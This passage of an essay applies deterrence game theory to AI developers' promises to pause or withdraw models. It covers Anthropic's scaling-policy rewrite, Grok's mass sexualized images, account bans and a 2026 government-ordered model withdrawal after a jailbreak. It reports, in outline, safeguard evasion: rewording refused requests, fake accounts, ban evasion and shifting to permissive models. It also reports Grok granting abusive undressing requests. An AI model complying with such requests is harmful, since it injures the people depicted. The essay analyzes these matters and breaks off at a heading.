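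Anthropic had also loosened smaller rules after breaking them. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. The new version of its policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic said that rushing made the tests worse and that the lapses had posed minimal risk. It was candid to publish the lapses, since outsiders would probably never have noticed them, but a company that sets its own deadlines can extend them after missing one.

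### Whether a promise counts if its maker can rewrite it

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had earlier helped to develop the idea of such policies, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that causing a substantial voluntary pause had not been a core goal. He hoped that governments would treat companies' policies as a "floor" for regulation if they had the will to reduce the risks of AI, and wrote that the policies might otherwise be the best anyone could get. He also hoped the policies would make it common knowledge which abilities were dangerous and how they could lead to harm.

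Governments did build on these policies to some extent. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, reports that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But the private hopes of the pause's supporters do not change what Anthropic told the public it would do. The company stated the promise on the second page of its policy and said it would plan its finances around it, and a reader in 2023 could not have known that some of the people behind the idea cared little about the pause.

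Critics replied that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment. They are right that Anthropic could release itself from its promise. Unlike Schelling's house buyer, it had made no bet that it would lose by breaking its word. From the beginning, its board could change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company said so. Rewriting the policy might bring criticism and embarrassment, but no outsider could make the company pause.

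Still, a promise like this can affect a company's work before anyone has to keep it. Suppose finishing a model's safeguards on time would cost 5 and delaying its release would cost 50. Managers who see even a 20% chance that the board will insist on a delay expect to lose 10 on average by being late, so they finish the safeguards on time. Anthropic counts this pressure among the policy's past successes. It now hopes to get the same effect by publishing safety goals and grading its own progress. Missing a goal is embarrassing but doesn't stop a release, so managers have less to fear from being late.

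GovAI thought it was better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a promise it would not honor. This is persuasive if Anthropic had already decided that it would not pause alone. In that case, regulators who relied on the old text would have been counting on a protection that did not exist, and they may have seen less need for a law. But Anthropic revised the policy before a situation arose that would have tested it, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept its promise. The revision made the stated policy more accurate partly because it released the company from that promise.

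### Where the comparison with 1954 holds

Dulles and Anthropic both announced a step that would have done them serious harm, and both became less definite when people asked when they would take it. In March 1954 Dulles explained that he had claimed the capacity to retaliate but had not promised to use it every time. Anthropic's clarification of April 2026 similarly left the company free to pause without promising that it would. But Dulles had chosen vague words from the start, whereas Anthropic began with a specific promise and replaced it openly, keeping the old versions on its website.

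A lead over rivals mattered in both cases. The American threat became less believable as the Soviet Union caught up, and Anthropic's main remaining promise to delay applies only while the company believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic's rivals do not retaliate when it pauses, but they can take its customers and its place at the front of the field, so a pause also becomes more damaging to Anthropic as they catch up.

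The comparison fails because the two statements were meant to influence different people. Dulles wanted to frighten the Soviet and Chinese governments, whereas Anthropic wanted to reassure the public, set an example for other developers and encourage regulation. Uncertainty about whether the threat would be carried out could help Dulles, because even a small chance of nuclear war might deter an attack. But people who want protection from a dangerous model are less reassured the more they doubt that the company will hold it back.

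Like Dulles's threat, Anthropic's promise might never be tested. The public would be safe without a pause as long as the safeguards were always ready in time. If they were late, only an actual pause would protect anyone, so the willingness condition applied fully to Anthropic's promise even though the weight condition did not.

### What other companies promised

Other developers also promised to hold back dangerous models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The pledge contains no exception that lets a company proceed because its rivals are careless, but each company chooses its own thresholds and no outside body enforces them.

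In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said the policy helped satisfy the Seoul pledge. Version 3.0 fits the pledge less easily, since Anthropic no longer promises to keep the risk of its models acceptably low regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic could reconcile the two by defining an intolerable risk as one that its own model adds to the risks already present. Under that definition, a company could release a very dangerous model without breaking its pledge if similar models were already available.

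OpenAI made its exception explicit in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This exception was narrower in one respect than Anthropic's footnote of the following month. It applied only after a rival had released its system, while Anthropic's also covered a rival that was about to cross the threshold.

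Exceptions like these could trigger one another. If one company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second may lower its own requirements, and a third may then cite both to justify doing the same. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits this effect but does not stop the general standard from falling. Each company could also correctly believe that its own model adds little to the danger, even though all the models together add a great deal.

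*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* offers some evidence of how well companies keep easier promises. It scored the conduct of 16 companies, the original 15 and Apple, which joined in 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers relied on what companies had disclosed, so the scores measure how much the public could verify and may understate what the companies did. None of these commitments required a company to give up a finished product, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a company would keep a promise to do that.

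### Why holding back a model is easier than withdrawing one

In September 2026 OpenAI decided to hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision is better evidence than any policy document that a leading developer will sometimes give up sales, but it does not show that OpenAI would withdraw a model people were already using.

A company that withholds a new model keeps its existing products on sale. No hospital or software firm has built anything on the new model, so no service breaks and few contracts are at risk, though customers who expected it may be disappointed. The developer has already spent the money on training whether or not it releases the model, and it may still use the model for its own research. In the game between the user and the developer, withdrawal brought a benefit of 30 at a cost of 100. If withholding brings the same benefit at a cost of 20, the company gains 10 and has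 reason to withhold the model even without a promise.

Withholding a model costs more the longer it lasts, because the model loses value as rivals release better ones. If withholding costs 5 a month and the total benefit is 30, the company comes out ahead only if it waits less than six months. A short delay is therefore weak evidence that a company would accept a pause with no end date.

Nine months after Anthropic stopped promising to pause on its own, it did so. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It had also delayed training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

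In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress. In the essay that announced the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he described the company's latest steps as voluntary and unilateral. He still thought that stopping AI development altogether was "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely. That promise makes no exception for what rivals do, but it depends on what the company's own leaders believe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

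Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, and that the company faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates it had once counted as its closest allies. The jump suggests that withholding a model can cost a developer much less than its managers fear, but one day's share price is weak evidence. Investors may have been reacting to something else, or may have taken the pause as a sign that the unreleased models were very powerful. When Anthropic did take models out of service in June 2026, it acted under a US government order.

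A pause that costs a company little money is also less persuasive to other companies. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, describes a hypothetical case in which Anthropic cannot make its new models safe and its lead has shrunk to one month. Amodei then announces that the company will pause alone and indefinitely, to put as much pressure as possible on other companies. Such an announcement would work like the sunk costs Fearon described, because a company that did not believe its own warning would be unlikely to accept such a large loss to give it. If a company's shares rise when it pauses, its rivals have less reason to conclude that it is alarmed.

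## Punishing the user: xAI's warning over Grok, and account bans

A developer can also keep its model in service and punish the people who misuse it. Elon Musk threatened to do this in January 2026. His company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot available on his social network, X. On December 29, 2025, X added a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results as public replies, so a woman could receive the picture of herself as a notification, and anyone could share it.

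On January 3 Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. X's safety account repeated the warning and said the company removed illegal content, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the police where necessary. Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that three days later Grok was still granting requests to put women in transparent bikinis.

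The threat was easy to believe because xAI would lose almost nothing by suspending an account, and American law already required the company to report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as Michigan Public (2026) notes. But Musk threatened only people who made illegal content, and many of the bikini pictures were probably legal in the United States. DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*, point out that X's own rules also banned images that sexually objectify people without their consent. Because Musk's warning was narrower than those rules, a user who wanted a picture of a classmate in a bikini could take it as a sign that X would not punish him.

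### Three million images

The best-known estimate of how many sexualized images Grok generated comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between December 29 and January 9, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to all 4.6 million gives about three million sexualized images in 11 days. About 0.5% of the sample, included in the 65%, appeared to show children, which gives roughly 23,000 such images.

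With a sample this large, sampling error should shift the estimate of three million by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children depends on about 100 sampled images, so by the same calculation the true number could be from 18,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in classifying the images could matter more. The center also did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

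The New York Times (2026) made a deliberately conservative estimate that at least 41% of 4.4 million posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. The center's figure for women was almost two million, so the two counts roughly agree. Neither total shows whether Musk's warning worked, because it came partway through the period the center sampled and a single total can't show whether requests fell afterward.

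### What made xAI change the feature

X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical barriers to undressing real people on January 14. Engadget noted reports that the separate Grok app was still undressing them. Requiring payment probably made users easier to identify and replacement accounts more expensive, but it also meant xAI would earn money from anyone who kept misusing the feature.

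By then others were threatening xAI. India gave X 72 hours to take down unlawful content and act against the users responsible. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation, French prosecutors widened an existing one, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Neither company had replied by late January, but Apple had privately threatened that month to remove Grok, according to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026).

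Apple was a good example of an outside enforcer, one that can impose a penalty whether or not the developer agrees. Removing one app would have hurt Apple little but deprived xAI of an important route to iPhone users. xAI could also have satisfied Apple fairly easily by suspending image editing until it had fixed the problem. Google had done much the same after its Gemini model produced pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, switching off image generation while it worked on a fix.

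DiResta and Szóka credit foreign regulators and public outrage with forcing Musk to act. The order of events supports their explanation, though so many threats arrived at once that nobody can say which mattered most. DiResta and Szóka don't cite users' fear of punishment as a cause.

### The first lawsuit against a user

On July 14, 2026, xAI sued one of its users for the first time. In *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, Brittain (2026) reported that the defendant was a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleged that he had uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and minors and tried to turn them into sexual images. It said he had opened several accounts under false identities and kept rewording requests after Grok refused them.

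xAI asked the court for damages and for an order barring the man from Grok. It also wants him to pay its costs if his victims sue the company, according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026).

The suit adds little to the punishment of a man who already faces criminal charges. It may do more to deter other people, who seldom hear about account bans but could read about this case in the news. It may also help xAI defend itself in other cases. The Next Web points out that the company is defending itself in London and Baltimore, and is under investigation in Paris, over whether it is responsible for what Grok makes. In the Texas suit, xAI argues that a determined user defeated its safeguards. That gives the company a reason to bring more such suits, which makes its threat to sue more believable. But it also gives xAI a reason to pick the defendants who best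 support its argument, who may not be the worst offenders.

xAI said in its complaint that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the clearing house, resulting in at least 244 arrests. If these figures are accurate, xAI carries out its threats on a large scale, but arrests were rare, at about one for every 300 reports. That ratio is only a rough guide, because one person can be the subject of many reports and the police may take months to act.

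Like Anthropic's ban totals, these figures mean little without the number of offenders who escaped. Assuming each suspended account belonged to a different person, xAI caught 87% of offenders if 60,000 people misused Grok, but only 1% if five million did. The figures also do not show that fear of suspension deterred anyone. Suspensions rise when a company gets better at detection or when more people misuse the product. To measure deterrence, xAI would have to compare how often people attempted misuse before and after they learned of the suspensions, while its safeguards stayed the same.

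One case suggests that detection was sometimes very poor. The Ars Technica article *Lawsuit* describes a complaint against xAI alleging that a man used Grok to make 7,000 sexually explicit images from a photograph of his stepdaughter. According to the complaint, xAI's child safety system seems to have intervened only once, after an especially violent prompt, and its report alerted the police. The court has not yet tested this account, but if it is right, the man had good reason to think that each request would go unnoticed.

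### Who gets banned, and who comes back

Large developers routinely ban accounts and describe the most serious cases in regular reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those it banned included Russian spies breaking into Ukrainian and European government systems, engineers in Yemen designing guided missiles, and a Chinese studio whose dating apps matched users with AI characters it presented as real people. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they are good evidence of how determined offenders behave but not of how everyone else does.

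Anthropic found most of them through its own monitoring but sometimes needed help. Investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, tipped it off about a man producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offending on OpenAI's service led Anthropic to an account mass-producing political posts in Kenya. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian fraud ring that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Detection therefore depends partly on companies sharing what they know, because each sees only part of an operation.

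Several of the people Anthropic banned came back quickly. In May 2026 one of its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application was for research intended to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. It banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay network behind them. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. The platform also began sending biology questions to more permissive models.

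Large companies can do this with thousands of accounts. Anthropic found that Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, was using fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. OpenAI has disclosed a similar campaign involving more than 15,000 accounts, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

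Some offenders had little reason to return because they had already got what they needed. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned him, but the platform runs on the service's own computers with a locally installed model, so the ban did not affect it.

OpenAI's reports show the same limits. On October 8, 2026, the company announced that it had banned two groups of accounts, one in Russia and one in Iran, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian group controlled a fake research center in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the operators had hidden their location. They used ChatGPT mainly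 to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material, so losing it would have slowed their reporting more than their propaganda.

A year earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described "recidivism" by another operation, probably from Russia. Its members were using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

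These cases do not show that most banned users return, because people who give up after a ban and people who return unrecognized leave nothing to report.

### Why bans are easy to believe and easy to escape

The threat of a ban is believable because, as in the worked game, carrying it out costs the developer almost nothing. But the offender can open another account. Suppose a fraud ring earns 4 a month by using a model, and each new account costs it 1, including the fake identity. If the developer catches the ring once a month, the ring still keeps 3 and can treat the ban as a business expense. To make the fraud unprofitable, the developer would have to catch each new account within about a week or make each one cost the ring more than 4.

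Anthropic looks for the habits of people it has already banned, and it can require users it suspects to verify their identity. Identity checks make it harder to open a new account, but they also burden honest customers, and criminals can get round them with stolen credentials. One activist hacker worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Shutting off a stolen key also interrupts service for the customer who owns it.

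Bans are therefore likely to deter casual offenders more than professional ones. A student whose only account is in his own name would lose the work saved in it, while a state agency or an organized fraud ring treats accounts as replaceable.

The offender may also turn to a different model. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought both had weaker safeguards. This is the clearest case in Anthropic's report of someone abandoning an attempt. Safeguards can discourage misuse without any threat of punishment, although here they also led the offender to switch models.

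Account bans can't stop people from using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasizes Chinese open-weight models, although the two groups OpenAI had just banned were using ChatGPT. Lieff Cabraser, a law firm suing xAI on behalf of people whose photographs Grok users altered, alleges that "nudify" apps are built on open-weight models from Stability AI. A user whom xAI bans may find such an app the same day, though he could no longer post the picture directly under his victim's messages on X.

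### Certainty and severity

In the worked game, a 50% chance of losing 10 is as good a deterrent as a 5% chance of losing 100. But most of the evidence from criminology suggests that real offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size.

Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed this research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. He added that this evidence concerns the chance of getting caught, and that there is much less evidence about the chance of conviction or prison after an arrest.

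Some of the best evidence comes from events that changed policing for reasons unrelated to ordinary crime. After terrorists bombed a Jewish community center in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police outside the city's Jewish and Muslim institutions. The economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks, but found no clear fall one or two blocks away.

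Evidence that harsher penalties deter crime is weaker. Offenders in Florida face much harsher sentences once they turn 18, but David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending hardly fell at that age. Severe penalties do sometimes deter. Under California's three-strikes law, a third conviction could bring a sentence of 25 years to life, and Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated that this reduced arrests among people with two strikes by 17% to 20%. But the state had to imprison people for decades to get that effect.

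These findings suggest that xAI would deter more people from misusing Grok by detecting more abusive requests than by threatening larger lawsuits. But most of the studies concern street crime, where an offender can see a police officer on the corner. A user can't see a developer's monitoring, and Nagin stressed that researchers knew little about how people judge their risk of getting caught. The studies of severity mostly compare long sentences with longer ones, so they don't show that a trivial penalty would work if it were certain.

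That last limit matters most for account bans, since an offender who can easily open another account loses little even if detection is certain. Reports to the police are different, because a new email address doesn't protect an offender from arrest. A developer could probably deter more misuse by people within reach of the police if it publicized that it reports serious offenses, but this could not deter a foreign intelligence service.

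### Refusing a powerful customer

It is easy to punish a customer who can't retaliate. In September 2025, Microsoft punished a more powerful one when it cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli military. *The Guardian* had reported in August, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

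In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's account and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defense ministry. Microsoft relied on its own business records and did not read the customer's data. An earlier review that spring had found no evidence of misuse.

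The case shows that a large company will sometimes penalize a government customer, at least after journalists have exposed the misuse. The decision was easier for Microsoft because it gave up only a small part of its business with Israel. Its other work for the country, including cybersecurity, continued. But the punishment was also light. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's European data center within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Another military customer might conclude that Microsoft would act if newspapers exposed misuse, and that the customer should have a second supplier ready.

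In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was refusing certain uses in advance, not punishing misuse that had already happened. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon would not accept a supplier's restrictions and insisted on the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems. Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon carried out the threat.

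The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court accepted this argument by two votes to one and upheld the designation. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on October 13. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

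Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence of willingness to carry out a threat than millions of account bans, because the company knew that refusing would harm it. It does not show that Anthropic would cut off a government that was already using Claude in a way it had forbidden. That would be harder, since soldiers might be depending on the model. The appeals court's decision also makes threatening to cut off a customer riskier for American developers. A developer can make that threat only if it keeps some control over the model after the customer starts using it, and the government has now persuaded a court to treat that control as a reason to exclude the developer as a supplier.

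## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every customer, three days after releasing them. The US Commerce Department had ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic could comply only by turning them off. Nobody had reported a serious crime committed with either model.

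Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model. Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around those safeguards (a jailbreak). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

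Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Then on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with the White House about something else, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI*. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At about 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, but the company did not do so. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. the models were offline.

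Accounts of that afternoon differ. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that a source close to Anthropic denied the company had refused to resolve the issue. But both sides agree that Anthropic kept the models running when officials asked it to stop, and disabled them after receiving a letter that threatened criminal and civil penalties. The game between the user and the developer predicts this, because the developer does better by withdrawing the models only when the penalty for refusing is large enough.

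### From some users to all of them

Lutnick's letter required a license before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the letter covered a French tourist in Boston as well as a user in Paris. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the rules cover this kind of access, because someone who sends prompts to a model never sees its weights or code.

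The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company shut out Americans too, even though the order allowed them to keep using the models. Anthropic's older models stayed in service.

Anthropic's many foreign-national employees also lost access to models they needed for their work. The order could reach staff in allied countries such as Canada and Britain, according to DW. Nearly a week later, many workers still had little idea why the government had acted, NDTV reported.

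Mythos 5 came back first because Anthropic knew who its customers were. On June 26 the Commerce Department approved access for a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 had far too many users for the government to approve them this way.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

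Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Sacks and other officials stressed the jailbreak. One official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its computer systems, which might take a few weeks.

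These reasons call for different remedies. A better safeguard would address the jailbreak but would not stop a Chinese agency from opening an account under a false name. Strengthening government systems takes time whatever Anthropic does. Officials had also begun to distrust the company before anyone found the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to the 111 that the government had approved to receive Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

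Anthropic disputed the evidence in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In later tests, the company found that an older Claude model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

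Anthropic also argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected to the procedure used and called for a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor, but some outsiders agreed that it was. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, also concluded that there had been no real jailbreak, but thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down anyway.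 Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards, so officials had some reason to treat a flaw in those safeguards as serious until they had examined it.

### Whether the order was political

Four months earlier, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and some observers suspected that the June order was part of the same dispute. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, raised the possibility of "political retribution". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the order's breadth unprecedented and said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. The legal basis adds to the suspicion, because the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries but applied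 it to foreigners from every country.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. According to Anthropic, researchers from that center tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the findings of the government's own testers give the order only limited support, though strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

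Other facts count against a purely political explanation. The warning came from an investor that stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated, and another official said rival models had not reached the level of ability that worried the government. OpenAI also went through government reviews of a new model that month and called them unsustainable. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be odd if its aim were to punish Anthropic. Officials probably did fear the model, and the earlier dispute probably made them quicker to take drastic action.

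### What changed before July 1

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). If weaker models could already do what the jailbreak had allowed, the classifier made the world only slightly safer, and the government probably gained more from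 the earlier access.

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### What the withdrawal cost

Nobody has published a figure for the sales Anthropic lost. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the suspension frustrated customers in cybersecurity and technology. Anthropic reportedly offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded for the new model. One customer, Legion LegalTech, went to federal court to overturn the order, The Next Web (2026) reported.

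The lasting financial harm seems to have been small. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) still forecast annualized revenue of about $93 billion in May 2027, the same as before the order. But FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public before May 21, 2027, from about 88% to 78%. It also cut the low end of its range for the company's market value from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion after the models returned. Anthropic priced its share offering on November 18, 2026.

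Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous three months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered this growth slow for the company, but blamed unpopular models, competition from OpenAI and a requirement that Anthropic keep Fable customers' data, which it retains for 30 days to help investigate jailbreaks. The quarter began on the day Fable returned, so its revenue would reflect only damage that lasted after the withdrawal ended.

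In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that similar orders could follow and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list almost every risk they can think of in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence of how much harm Anthropic expected.

Withdrawing Fable caused unusually little disruption. It had been on sale for three days, so few customers could have built products on it, and Anthropic's older models could do much of the same work. The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model from everyone within hours and bring it back within weeks. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and software firms had relied on for a year would be much more disruptive.

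### Who a withdrawal punishes

Massive retaliation would have killed huge numbers of people who had no part in the Soviet government's decisions. But it would also have destroyed much of what that government valued, and Soviet leaders could not have moved to another country and carried on. Withdrawing a model harms the developer and every customer, while the person who misused it can often switch to another. According to Anthropic's tests, someone who wanted only what Amazon's jailbreak had produced could have got it from several other models, including a Chinese one that Lutnick had no power to withdraw.

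In the basic game, the user loses 10 if the model disappears. If he can switch to a similar model, he might lose only 1, for the trouble of opening an account and adjusting his prompts. He still gains 4 from misuse.

| What happens | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| The user refrains | 0 | 0 |
| The user misuses the model, the developer keeps it running | 4 | 0 |
| The user misuses the model, the developer withdraws it | 4 − 1 = 3 | 30 − 100 = −70 |

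The user now does better by misusing the model whatever the developer does. To deter him, the chance of withdrawal times 1 would have to exceed 4, which is impossible because a chance can't be higher than 1. Even if the developer removed all doubt that it would act, by making an enforceable bet like Schelling's house buyer, the user would still misuse the model.

In the nuclear case, by contrast, the threatened loss was enormous, but it was doubtful that the threat would be carried out. A developer cannot deter misuse by making withdrawal certain if the resulting loss is too small.

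If a million other customers each value the model at 10, a withdrawal takes 10 million from them to take 1 from him. The withdrawal could deter him only if he would lose more than 4 by switching, and that requires a model with an ability he needs and can't find elsewhere. Mythos 5 may have been such a model for some hackers. That advantage lasts only until a rival catches up, and someone who needs the model for a single attack may finish before the developer withdraws it.

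### An invitation to provoke a shutdown

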